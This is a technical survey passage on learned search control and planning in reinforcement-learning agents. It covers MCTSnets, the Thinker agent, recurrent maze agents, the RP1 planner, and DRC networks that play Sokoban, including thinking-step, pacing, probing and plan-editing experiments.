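MCTSnets keep the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replace its formulas with neural networks. Each position in the tree has a vector of numbers instead of a count and an average, and four networks work with these vectors:

- The embedding network reads a new position and produces its first vector.
- The simulation policy reads a position's vector and gives a probability for following each move from there.
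- The backup network updates a position's vector using the vector of the position after it.
- The readout network turns the vector at the root into probabilities for the real move.

Training can therefore change how the search evaluates positions, where it explores next and how it passes findings back to the root. The rest is handwritten. Every simulation starts at the root and adds one position, the number of simulations is fixed in advance, and an exact simulator of the game supplies each new position.

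Guez and colleagues tested MCTSnets on Sokoban levels with four boxes. They trained the networks to predict correct moves, not to earn reward, because they wanted to concentrate on network design. They note that a policy gradient could also train an MCTSnet. They got the correct moves by running an ordinary tree search, with about 2,000 simulations per move, on 250,000 levels. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the MCTSnet gives to the correct move.

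Backpropagation can train the embedding, backup and readout networks, but not the simulation policy, because the search samples which moves to follow. REINFORCE can train the policy, but its basic form gives every sampled move the same credit, log p at the end of the search. The search may sample hundreds of moves before the agent makes a real one. If each of 25 simulations goes one move deeper than the last, the search samples 0 + 1 + … + 24 = 300 moves.

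To divide the credit more precisely, Guez and colleagues use the fact that the search can give an answer after any simulation. Let ℓₘ be the loss the network would have if it stopped after simulation m. The reward for that simulation is the improvement it brought,

rₘ = ℓₘ₋₁ − ℓₘ,

and the credit for the moves sampled in it also includes later improvements, discounted by a factor γ:

Rₘ = rₘ + γ rₘ₊₁ + γ² rₘ₊₂ + … , up to the last simulation.

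The update to the simulation policy is then proportional to Σₘ Rₘ ∇log π(zₘ), where zₘ stands for the moves sampled in simulation m. This is a policy gradient in which the actions are steps of the search.

The table works through an invented example with four simulations, in which the first leaves the correct move with a probability of 0.25.

| Simulation | p afterwards | Loss | Basic REINFORCE credit | Credit, γ = 1 | Credit, γ = 0.5 | Credit, γ = 0 |
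|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Basic REINFORCE penalises all three simulations equally, even though the third doubled the probability of the correct move. With γ = 1, each simulation is instead credited with the total improvement from the start of that simulation to the end of the search. The resulting gradient estimate is right on average and less noisy than that of basic REINFORCE, especially for later simulations.

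The second simulation is hard to credit because it brought no improvement itself but may have opened the line that the third completed. With γ = 1 it gets as much credit as the third, and with γ = 0 it gets none. A lower γ reduces noise but undervalues simulations that only help later ones. In the experiments, values below 1 worked better than γ = 1, although the advantage shrank late in training.

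With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnets solved 84 per cent of levels. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value solved about 30 per cent with the same number of simulations, and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnets. With a learned prior as well, it solved about 65 per cent. The version with both is the fairer comparison, because it shows what a handwritten search loop can do with two good estimates.

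Some of the remaining advantage comes from richer evaluations and backups. An MCTSnet that chose its simulated moves at random performed reasonably well. Training the simulation policy with basic REINFORCE improved on that, and the best results came from combining per-simulation credit with a simulation policy that also used a learned prior and information about the positions after each move. When Guez and colleagues used the prior alone to choose simulated moves, the network did well, but not as well as the best version. Search control therefore improved, but this accounts for only part of the gap between 30 and 84 per cent.

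### Model queries as actions

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives the agent more freedom and trains it on reward. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model of its environment. In each step, it chooses a move to try and whether to return to the present position afterwards, and the model predicts what the move would lead to. A 40-move Sokoban episode therefore becomes 800 actions, 760 of them imaginary.

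This arrangement makes the discrete choices inside a search ordinary actions, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through them. Each choice has its own probability and ∇log π, so any policy-gradient method can train it. The agent earns the usual reward for real steps and none for imaginary ones. Chung and colleagues adjust the discount so that the 19 imaginary steps don't reduce the weight of later rewards. An imaginary step gets credit if the agent goes on to earn more than the critic expected.

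A reward at the end of 800 actions would be a very noisy guide to which questions were worth asking, but the critic can provide an earlier signal. Suppose that in the level with the bend, the critic estimates a return of 3, and the agent then imagines walking past the near box and finds a line worth 5. If the critic raises its estimate to 5, the step that found the line gets a credit of about 0 + 5 − 3 = 2 immediately, well before the level ends. This closely resembles the per-simulation credit in MCTSnets.

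Chung and colleagues also tried adding this signal as an extra reward whenever an imaginary step improved the best line found so far. It made learning only slightly faster at the start. They conclude that real rewards are enough, and suggest that the critic may already provide a similar signal, because the agent's input includes the predicted return of the best line.

That input also gives the agent a suggested policy, a value estimate and a summary of the lines it has tried, for both the present position and the one it is imagining. The summary lists each move's number of visits and the average and best returns found beyond it, much as Monte Carlo tree search would. The agent also sees the model's internal representation of the imagined position. A separate network, which learns to predict what happened in real play, provides the model, the suggested policy and the value estimate.

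The table gives the percentage of Sokoban levels that different agents solved after the same amount of real play.

| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88 | 95 |
| Recurrent agent without a built-in planner, original results | 80 | 93 |
| The same recurrent agent, rerun by Chung and colleagues | 68 | 92 |
| IMPALA, an actor-critic method, with a standard deep network | 14 | 45 |
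| I2A, which imagines lines according to a fixed scheme | 21 | 43 |
| Dreamer-v3, which trains its policy inside a learned model | 12 | 32 |
| MuZero | 0 | 21 |

A more direct comparison uses the same actor-critic algorithm with and without the imaginary steps. After 50 million frames, the agent solved 94.5 per cent of levels with them and 56.7 per cent without. Thinker only narrowly beat the recurrent agent, though, and took about seven days to train on Chung and colleagues' hardware, while the recurrent agent took two.

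The Thinker agent learned to search differently from Monte Carlo tree search, although in principle it could have learned to imitate it. Tree search goes back to the root after adding one new position. The agent usually followed a line several moves further and was more likely to go back when the line looked bad, for example after imagining a box push that could not be undone. Chung and colleagues describe its plans as deep and narrow. The agent chose its real move based on how often it had tried each move in its search and how good the results were, and the best return found had the most influence.

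Chung and colleagues also compared the learned search with Monte Carlo tree search run on the same learned model. Tree search needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with 19 imaginary steps. Since both used the same predictions, suggested policy and value estimates, a better heuristic in the model can't account for the difference. The agent's choice of imaginary moves also mattered, because its performance fell considerably when they were replaced with random ones.

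However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate search control. The agent had access to the model's internal representation, which tree search doesn't use, so its own network may have learned extra heuristics for judging positions. The result is still good evidence that reinforcement learning improved search control.

In other experiments, the agent failed to learn at all without the suggested policy and the value estimates it was given. It needed either the summaries or its memory to learn to plan, because with neither it couldn't recall the lines it had already tried. The imagined lines were at most five moves long, so the value estimate had to account for the rest of the level. Allowing ten moves slowed learning at first and made little difference in the end.

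On 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 261 per cent of the human level with imaginary steps and 102 per cent without them. The imaginary steps helped most in games with fast-moving objects, and gave no apparent advantage in some games where a single action changes little. In Q*bert, for instance, the agent chooses where to jump only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan covers one real decision.

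### Learning when to imagine

The Thinker agent has to use all 19 imaginary steps, even when the right move is obvious. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) trained agents that can choose whether to think. The paper is about how people and rats plan, but its agents also provide a simple test of learned search control.

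Each agent is a recurrent network with 100 units that navigates a four-by-four maze. Every episode has new walls and a new hidden goal. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it restarts from a random square and tries to return, as many times as it can in 20 seconds of simulated time. At each step it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. The network then receives as input the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal.

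The agent cannot move while it imagines a route, and each imagined route takes as much time as 0.3 of a move. Imagining a route therefore helps only if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 of a move on average. Under the usual policy gradient, a search that finds the same answer with half the work gets no extra credit. Here, such a search gets more reward because the agent can use the time it saves to reach the goal again.

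Jensen and colleagues trained the agents with a policy gradient, and separately trained them to predict the next square and the location of the goal. The choice to imagine is an action, so it gets credit from later rewards like any other. Training can also change the weights that use the result. But the imagined moves are samples from the agent's ordinary policy for moving, and backpropagation doesn't run through them. Training therefore doesn't directly encourage the agent to imagine informative routes. The agent learns when to search and how to use the results, but it doesn't learn a separate rule for choosing which routes to imagine.

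After training, the agents spent about 30 per cent of their steps imagining. They imagined more often when they were far from the goal and when they had just arrived at a new starting square. People playing the same game also took longer to move in those situations.

Three experiments suggest that this use of imagination was well judged:

- When Jensen and colleagues made the agents imagine a set number of routes before returning to the goal, more routes led to shorter journeys, up to at least 15. If the network went through the same steps but didn't receive the results, the improvement was much smaller. The benefit came mainly from the imagined routes themselves and not from extra ticks.
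- The agents collected fewer rewards when they weren't allowed to imagine. They also did worse with the same number of imagined routes at random times, so they had learned when imagining was useful.
- An imagined route that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take its first move, while one that failed made that move less likely. Jensen and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful routes from exactly the same maze, square and hidden state, so the outcome of the route must have caused the difference.

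This nearly meets the definition of a search, since the agent proposes a route, checks where it leads, and is less likely to propose it again if it fails. It isn't clear that the agent remembers several routes and compares them. Jensen and colleagues think it's more likely that each result adjusts the agent's hidden state, which changes its policy and leads to a better next route. They didn't test whether the agent could remember several routes at once.

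The agents also imagined less as training continued and their ordinary policies improved, and smaller networks often imagined more than larger ones. This fits Vendrov's argument that a network will use its capacity for a direct policy where it can. In a maze with 16 squares, heuristics can eventually replace much of the imagining. After eight million episodes, the agents still sometimes found it worthwhile to imagine a route, even though doing so took time and gave them no information they couldn't in principle have computed immediately.

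### Learned planners in 2026

A learning algorithm can give more precise credit when it can calculate how each part of a plan affects the outcome. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, do this for simulated movement tasks, where actions are continuous quantities that a planner can adjust slightly. They call their planner RP1. It starts with a plan in which every action is zero and then repeats three steps:

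1. Use a learned world model to predict where the plan leads.
2. Use a critic to estimate how far that outcome is from the goal, and calculate how a small change to each action would affect the estimate.
3. Pass the plan, the estimate and these derivatives to a network, which changes the plan.

The learned part is the network in the third step. During its training, the world model and critic stay fixed, and backpropagation runs from the critic's final estimate back through the model and every revision of the plan. Training adjusts each weight according to its calculated effect on the final plan, so it doesn't need to try random changes to see which work. The network doesn't receive the present state or the goal directly, which makes it harder to memorise what to do in particular situations. Sommer and Schilling designed it this way so that it would learn a rule for improving plans.

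The planner is trained on the critic's estimate of an imagined outcome, rather than on reward from real attempts as in a standard policy gradient. The critic learns from recorded experience. If the model or critic is wrong, the planner will learn to find plans that only look good.

In one task, an agent has to get through a doorway into another room. The strongest handwritten planner, CEM, samples many plans, keeps the best ones and samples more plans like them. It ran the world model 9,000 times for each decision, while RP1 ran it nine times, with extra work each time to calculate derivatives. The table shows success rates with one of the two world models.

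| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, scoring plans by distance in the model's internal representation | 84.0 | 13.3 |
| CEM, with the learned critic | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| RP1, with the learned critic | 100.0 | 99.3 |

For the nearer goal, the critic accounts for all the improvement in success, and the learned planner only saves computation. For the more distant goal, RP1 did considerably better than CEM with the same critic. With the other world model, RP1 succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time at 100 steps, and no other planner exceeded 53.3 per cent. Since the world model and the critic were the same, the difference must come from how the planners used them.

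Sommer and Schilling also prove that a sufficiently flexible family of learned planners contains members that come as close as you like to the performance of a handwritten planner that adapts its setting to each kind of task, or do better. For example, suppose half of all tasks suit one setting and half suit another, and that the right setting has a cost of 1 and the wrong one a cost of 5. Using either setting throughout gives an average cost of 3, but a planner that could identify each kind of task and adapt would have a cost of 1.

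The theorem therefore concerns what a learned planner can express, and doesn't show that training will find such a planner. Sommer and Schilling say this, and add that RP1 must meet further conditions for the theorem to apply to it. The theorem also compares learned planners only with handwritten ones that use a single setting for every task. A programmer who knew how to recognise the two kinds of task could also write an adaptive planner.

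In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) learn search control without a reward gradient. They use a language model to write one set of rules for each kind of planning problem. Most of the rules must permit only safe options. A "choose" rule marks the decisions where only some options may work, and a fixed depth-first search tries those options in turn and backtracks when one fails.

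In Sokoban, for example, pushing one box first may make the level unsolvable, while pushing another first doesn't. An ordinary rule that allowed either push would be wrong, but a choose rule is correct because the search can try the second box if the first fails. If a solution involves four such decisions with three options each, there are at most 3⁴ = 81 sequences to try, however many positions the puzzle has.

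An adversary looks for problems on which the rules fail, and the language model revises the rules. The resulting programs solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than any of the three established planners in the comparison. The system learns search control, because the rules determine where the search branches and don't estimate how good a position is. But it receives an explicit failed example to correct, which is much more informative than a reward. Drexler and colleagues also show that any class of problems such rules can solve completely must be in NP, so no set of such rules can solve every Sokoban level unless NP equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt.

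### What gets credit once a model is available

Thinker answers part of this report's question by showing that standard reinforcement learning can improve search control, not only the estimates that a search uses, if each internal choice is an action with its own probability. The learning algorithm doesn't need to distinguish actions that happen only in a model from other actions.

However, none of these systems learns everything from reward. In Thinker and in the agents of Jensen and colleagues, the model is trained to predict, and the agent learns from reward how to use it. This is close to Demski's recommendation that a learner should get its gradient from a predictor. It also avoids much of the circularity he worries about, because the agent doesn't have to learn from reward alone both how the environment works and how to use that knowledge.

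Value estimates are just as important, because an agent that can't evaluate the lines it generates gets no useful learning signal for generating better ones. Thinker failed to learn without a suggested policy and value estimates, which fits this explanation, but Chung and colleagues removed the two together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. An agent may therefore need better heuristics before it can improve its search control.

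An ordinary recurrent network has no built-in simulator, command to return to the root, or record of the lines it has tried. To search, it would have to develop substitutes for all three in its hidden state, and the only training signal for them would be backpropagated from its real moves.

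## Model-free Sokoban agents that behave as if they plan

In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play Sokoban without giving it a simulator, a search tree or a record of the move sequences it had tried. The DRC solved more levels than every agent they compared it with, including several with built-in structure for planning.

### A network laid out like the board

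A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is arranged in a grid. In the Sokoban agent, each layer holds 32 memory values for every square of the board. The layer updates each square's values using a convolution over the three-by-three block centered on that square.

DRC(3,3), the version that did best in most of the tests, stacks three of these layers and runs the stack for three ticks per move. Each layer has its own weights, which stay the same from tick to tick. Each layer receives the picture of the board at every tick, and the top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer at the next tick. After the third tick, a small ordinary network takes the whole grid as input and produces a probability for each move and a value estimate.

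This design suits procedures that spread information across the board. For example, a layer could mark a square as reachable if it is free and a neighbouring square is already marked. One set of weights can store that rule, and applying it repeatedly spreads the marks outwards. Each layer can carry information about one square further, so a mark can travel roughly nine squares before each move, enough to cross the eight-by-eight playing area in a straight line but not to follow a long, winding corridor. The memory keeps the marks between moves, so the network can continue spreading them. Each layer also receives a summary of the activations over the whole board, which speeds up early learning but doesn't change final performance.

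Guez and colleagues still call the design general, because it uses only standard components and none of them represents a trial move or a branch of a tree. They tuned it on Sokoban and then used the same settings for other games, changing only the part that reads the picture. However, the ConvLSTM layers build in the assumption that nearby squares affect each other, and this matters a great deal. When the team replaced them with ordinary LSTM layers, which flatten the board into a single list of numbers, the agent solved 74 per cent of levels instead of 99 per cent.

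The agent learns with IMPALA, an actor-critic policy-gradient method. Two hundred copies of the agent play at once with slightly outdated parameters, and the algorithm reweights their experience to correct for this. The policy update is the one derived earlier, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. Backpropagation reaches back 20 moves, or 60 ticks. The discount factor is 0.97, so a reward 40 moves away counts for about 30 per cent of its full value. The network is never trained to predict the next position.

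### Results against other agents

The table gives the percentage of ordinary test levels each agent solved. All the agents learned from reward. I2A simulates sequences of moves in a learned model, ATreeC has a network shaped like a search tree, and VIN repeatedly updates a value for each location on a map.

| Agent | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
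| ResNet, a deep network without recurrence | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | 21 | 84 |
| Three ordinary LSTM layers, three ticks | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

A built-in planner can still help when it fits the task. In a simple navigation game, VIN solved 80 per cent of levels after a million steps, while the DRC solved only 30 per cent. After ten million steps the DRC was slightly ahead, solving 99 per cent to VIN's 97 per cent.

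The 99 per cent solve rate is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because most ordinary levels evidently need little more than a quick look at the board. To produce a harder set of levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC with one layer and one tick and erased its memory before every move. This network could not carry a plan from one move to the next, yet it solved about 95 per cent of ordinary levels. Results on the two harder sets are more informative. The "medium" set consists of levels that this network failed in ten attempts, and the "hard" set consists of levels that a stronger DRC also failed.

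Guez and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the computation between layers and ticks. A network with nine different layers and one tick per move learned more slowly at first than one with three layers and three ticks, but eventually solved more of the medium levels (94 per cent, against 91.5). One layer with nine ticks did less well. Repeating the same layers within a move therefore seems to speed up learning, as the toy model would suggest, but isn't necessary for the best final result. The nine-layer network does still reuse its layers from one move to the next. On the hard set, it solved 80 per cent of levels in under 48 minutes, while a handwritten tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent in 10 hours.

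#### Fewer levels and more boxes

An agent that had mostly memorised its training levels should do much worse on new ones, especially if it had trained on few levels. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. The larger network has more capacity to memorise, so this suggests that it used its extra computation for something that also works on new levels.

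When trained on only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues think a varied set helps because it contains easy levels from which an agent can work up to harder ones. An agent that never solves a level can't learn from the reward for solving it.

When the agents trained on four-box levels were tested on levels with seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. An earlier I2A agent's fell by 34 in the same kind of test. Good heuristics can also carry over to levels with more boxes, so these results are stronger evidence against memorisation than for search.

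### The effect of extra thinking steps

An agent that searches should do better with more time. Guez and colleagues made their trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC's success rate on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent, while an agent with a single ordinary LSTM layer didn't improve.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) studied this effect in much more detail in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, another version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps on ordinary levels only, then tested it with different numbers of thinking steps at the start of each level.

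On 50,000 medium levels, the agent's success rate rose from 76.6 per cent with no thinking steps to 81.3 per cent with six, and more than six brought no further improvement. With six steps, the agent solved about 29 per cent of the levels it had failed with none (6.9 per cent of all levels), but failed about 3 per cent of those it had solved (2.2 per cent of all levels). In another 19 per cent of levels it earned a higher return than it had without thinking, usually by finding a shorter solution, and in 5 per cent it still succeeded but earned a lower return.

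With the extra time, the agent behaved more patiently. On levels that it solved only with thinking steps, it took longer to put the first three boxes on targets but less time to place the fourth. In one example, the agent without thinking time made the same mistake as in the level with the bend. It pushed the wrong box first, and by the time it came back to the right one, another box could no longer reach its target. With thinking time, it pushed the right box first.

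The network tended to need more thinking steps on levels whose shortest solution was longer. But the number of thinking steps was only weakly related to the number of positions that A* expanded. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network uses different heuristics from their A* program, which added up the distances from boxes to targets. Another possibility is that the network needs time mainly to pass information along a long route, rather than to examine many alternatives.

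A comparison with a non-recurrent network raises a similar doubt. The DRC solved 42.8 per cent of hard levels, while a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solved 26.2 per cent. But Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared copies of the two networks that did equally well on ordinary levels, and found that these copies also did about equally well on harder ones. If the DRC searched and the ResNet relied on heuristics, we might expect the DRC copy to do better on the harder levels. The ResNet may have learned to search a few moves ahead in its many layers, or perhaps neither network's success depends on much search.

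### How the gain changed during training

By 70 million steps into training, about 3.5 per cent of the total, thinking steps already improved the agent's results considerably. After that, the gain kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the agent's heuristics improved, so fewer levels required thought. Jensen and colleagues' maze agents, which imagined fewer routes as training went on, may have changed in the same way. If so, training first built something like a search and then partly replaced it with heuristics on the easier levels.

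However, the gain could also shrink simply because the agent fails fewer levels without thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measure the gain as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. At 100 million training steps, the agent failed 52.1 per cent of medium levels without thinking steps. By the end of training, it failed 23.4 per cent, and adding six thinking steps reduced those failures by a fifth. The same proportional reduction at 100 million training steps would have been 10.4 percentage points. So the gain could have fallen from about 10 points to under 5 even if thinking remained just as effective on the levels that the agent still failed without it. The agent fails more of the hard levels, which may partly explain why the gain kept growing there.

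The search might also have become faster. If an early network needed 18 ticks to find a solution and a later one needed nine, extra thinking steps would help the later network less, even though its search had improved. A shrinking gain could therefore mean either that training replaced the search or that it improved the search. Researchers could try to tell which happened by testing early and late copies of the network on levels where following familiar local patterns leads to the wrong push.

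The growing gain on hard levels is better evidence that training improved the procedure, because the later network gained more from the same extra time. But it doesn't show which part improved, since a network that had become better at recognising trapped boxes would also gain more from each tick, even if its procedure hadn't changed.

### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. In one level, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues watched it go back and forth several times before solving the puzzle. When they gave it six thinking steps first, it went straight to the first box and played the same solution.

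They suspected that the agent was pacing to gain computing time, since every step gives it three more ticks. Most cycles on medium levels began within the first five steps, and adding six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early cycles. They then replaced each of the 13,702 cycles they had recorded with as many thinking steps as the cycle had lasted. In 82 per cent of cases, the agent did not begin another cycle within that same number of steps afterwards. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then behaved for at least 30 steps exactly as it had after the original cycle.

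Each step of pacing carries a penalty of 0.1. Leaving discounting aside, a four-step cycle has a total penalty of 0.4, while finishing a level gives a reward of 10, so the cycle offsets its penalty if it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points. Training can reinforce pacing directly because the steps are actions with their own probabilities, as are the imaginary steps in Thinker. If the agent has learned to pace when a level needs more thought, it has learned a simple form of search control. It would then also gain less from thinking steps that an experimenter adds, which may be another reason for the decline on medium levels.

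But a merely undecided agent would also pace. In a level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. It didn't need extra thought there, and the steps were wasted. Such hesitation also gives the network more ticks, and it would also disappear if the network had time to settle on a route before moving. A probe they trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly, so the network may not keep track of whether it is pacing. The experiments show that the agent uses the extra time, but not that it paces in order to get it.

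### How an agent could gain from time without searching

Bush and colleagues point out that mechanisms other than planning could produce this kind of behaviour. A small maze-solving network provides a working example. The author of *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* trained a recurrent convolutional network on nine-by-nine mazes, showing it the correct path for each one, and then ran it on a 33-by-33 maze. From pictures of its output at each pass, the author concluded that it works roughly like this:

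1. Mark the start and the goal as part of the path, and mark every dead end as not part of it.
2. Spread each mark along its corridor, one stretch per pass.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all but one of the corridors.
4. If any of those marks is positive, continue with a positive mark. Otherwise, continue with a negative one.

The mazes had no loops, so only the correct path remained at the end. This network needs more passes for larger mazes and works on mazes much bigger than those it was trained on, so it would pass both a thinking-time test and a test of transfer to larger problems. Yet it never proposes a route, finds that the route fails and tries another.

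A Sokoban network could do something similar by marking a target, then marking every square from which one push would bring a box onto a marked square, and repeating this until the marks stopped spreading. The squares left unmarked would be traps for a single box. With more ticks, the network would identify more distant traps, and the agent would avoid more fatal pushes. This is close to a breadth-first search for one box on an otherwise empty board, so some people would call it search, but it doesn't compare orders in which to push several boxes, which the level with the bend requires.

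The network might also need a few passes to get its memory into a normal working state. Its hidden state is blank at the start of a level, but most of its training experience comes from later in an episode, when the hidden state is full. An agent that would otherwise make an irreversible push with a blank hidden state could benefit from waiting, even if it worked nothing out while it waited. Showing the network a different level during the thinking steps would test this. If that helped as much as showing it the right level, the benefit would not come from planning. The ordinary LSTM that didn't gain from waiting is only a partial control, because its memory works differently and it cannot spread information across a grid.

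The smallest network, DRC(1,1), has one layer and one tick per move, but Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that it also solved more levels when given thinking steps, and that these steps removed more than 60 per cent of its early cycles. Unlike the larger network, it couldn't use more thinking steps to solve levels with longer solutions. A network can therefore benefit from thinking time even if its procedure is rather limited.

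DRC(3,3)'s procedure works on some boards larger than those it trained on, but it has a limited range and isn't always stable. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran the network on levels designed by people, many of them bigger than its training levels. It solved 51 of 60 levels in one beginners' collection, including most of those larger than ten by ten, but none of the 50 in a collection called "Sokoban". One level needed 128 thinking steps, far more than the six that were best on medium levels. On another, the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. The researchers also built levels where the agent must push boxes through zigzag lanes. It solved levels with up to five lanes on a 15-by-15 board and failed on anything larger, although the larger levels only repeat the same pattern.

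These experiments make it very unlikely that the network is a lookup table. They show that it computes its answer in stages, and that later stages often correct earlier ones. To find out whether it compares alternatives, researchers have to examine its internals. Bush and colleagues did this with probes, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the network's circuits.

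### The critic's share of the credit

In these agents, the actor and the critic share all the recurrent layers, so both the policy gradient and the critic's value loss train those layers. Guez and colleagues weight the value loss at 0.5, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues weight it at 0.25. Both groups also add a small term that keeps the policy from putting too much probability on one move.

To predict the return from a Sokoban position, the network has to estimate whether the agent will finish the level and how many steps it will take. Working out a solution would help with both estimates, and the prediction error provides a training signal at every step. Training the network to predict return might therefore have produced much of the procedure for finding solutions, while the policy gradient connected that procedure to the agent's moves.

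The published comparisons don't separate the two. Guez and colleagues also trained DRCs successfully with A3C, but that is another actor-critic method. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that preliminary runs with PPO, another common policy-gradient method, solved substantially fewer levels. The choice of algorithm therefore matters, but PPO normally trains a critic too. In another experiment, Guez and colleagues trained the networks to copy an expert's moves without using reward. DRC(3,3) again generalised better than DRC(1,1), which suggests that this advantage comes largely from the architecture. Bush and colleagues leave the role of architecture and other training factors to future work.

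One could test directly which training signal produces this behaviour by training three versions of the same network. In the first, both the policy gradient and the value loss would train the recurrent layers, as they do now. In the second, the critic would have a separate network, so only the policy gradient (with the small certainty term) would train the actor's recurrent layers. In the third, only the value loss would train the recurrent layers, and the policy gradient would train just the final layers that choose the move. If the second version still gained from thinking steps and got better at using them on hard levels, the policy gradient would be enough to produce this behaviour. Until someone runs such a test, the behaviour can only be attributed to actor-critic training as a whole, in a network whose layout makes step-by-step computation across a board easy to learn.

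## What the Sokoban network computes

The experiments with thinking steps show that the DRC reaches its answers in stages, but not what happens at each stage. To find out, Bush and colleagues decoded plans from the activations of a trained DRC(3,3) and then edited them. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the weights that build such plans in another DRC(3,3).

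### Plans stored square by square

A move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that a network that planned would store its plan square by square, and they looked for two pieces of information about each square:

- The agent's approach direction: will the agent step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, from which side will it come next time?
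- The box's push direction: will the agent push a box off this square later and, if so, which way will the next one go?

Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". In a good plan for the level with the bend, the agent enters the bend from the starting room. The box answer for the bend is "never", because the box that ends up there stays there. If the agent is about to make the greedy push, both answers are "never".

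The probes for these answers are very small, with 160 weights each. A probe's input is the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five answers equally. If 90 per cent of squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90 per cent accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19.

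The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares to their input helped a lot on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, so the network stores information about each square at that square's position. The raw board is a weak baseline, because a linear probe given only a few squares can't compute much about a route. The comparison does show that the network has already done computation that the probe can't do.

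Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after every tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, which they take as a sign that the plan improves. However, the score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a decision, good or bad. The extra levels that the agent solves after thinking are better evidence that its plans improve.

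They also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could decode the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved after five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent reliably gained from thinking only once its plan representations were fairly well formed. We would expect this if thinking steps worked by improving the plan. But many things about a network improve early in training, so the two measures could have risen together without one depending on the other.

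### Editing the plan

A probe scores each answer using a list of 32 weights. Adding the list for "never" to a square's activations makes the probe more likely to output "never" for that square. If the network uses the same information to choose its moves, its behaviour should change too.

Bush and colleagues tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 handmade levels by rotating and reflecting them. Each level had a short route and a long one, for walking to the boxes in one set and for pushing a box to a target in the other. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The experimenters marked the squares of the short route "never" and put a single direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained, random probes.

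| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's path in the final layer. Edits using the trained probes were much more consistent, so the network uses the information these probes detect.

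The edits gave the network only the first square of the long route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes then decoded a plan that followed the rest of that route, which the network must have filled in itself. When the experimenters did not also close the short route, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

This meets the condition that plans guide action. But editing a plan can't rule out that one heuristic produced the arrows and another followed them. Tests in which the right plan depends on something far away are more informative.

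### When one part of a plan rules out another

Bush and colleagues built levels with the same trap as the level with the bend. A corridor has one target at its entrance, and a box and a second target at its far end. The agent starts next to another box that it can push straight onto the entrance target. If it does, it can never reach the far box, so it has to push the first box out of the way instead.

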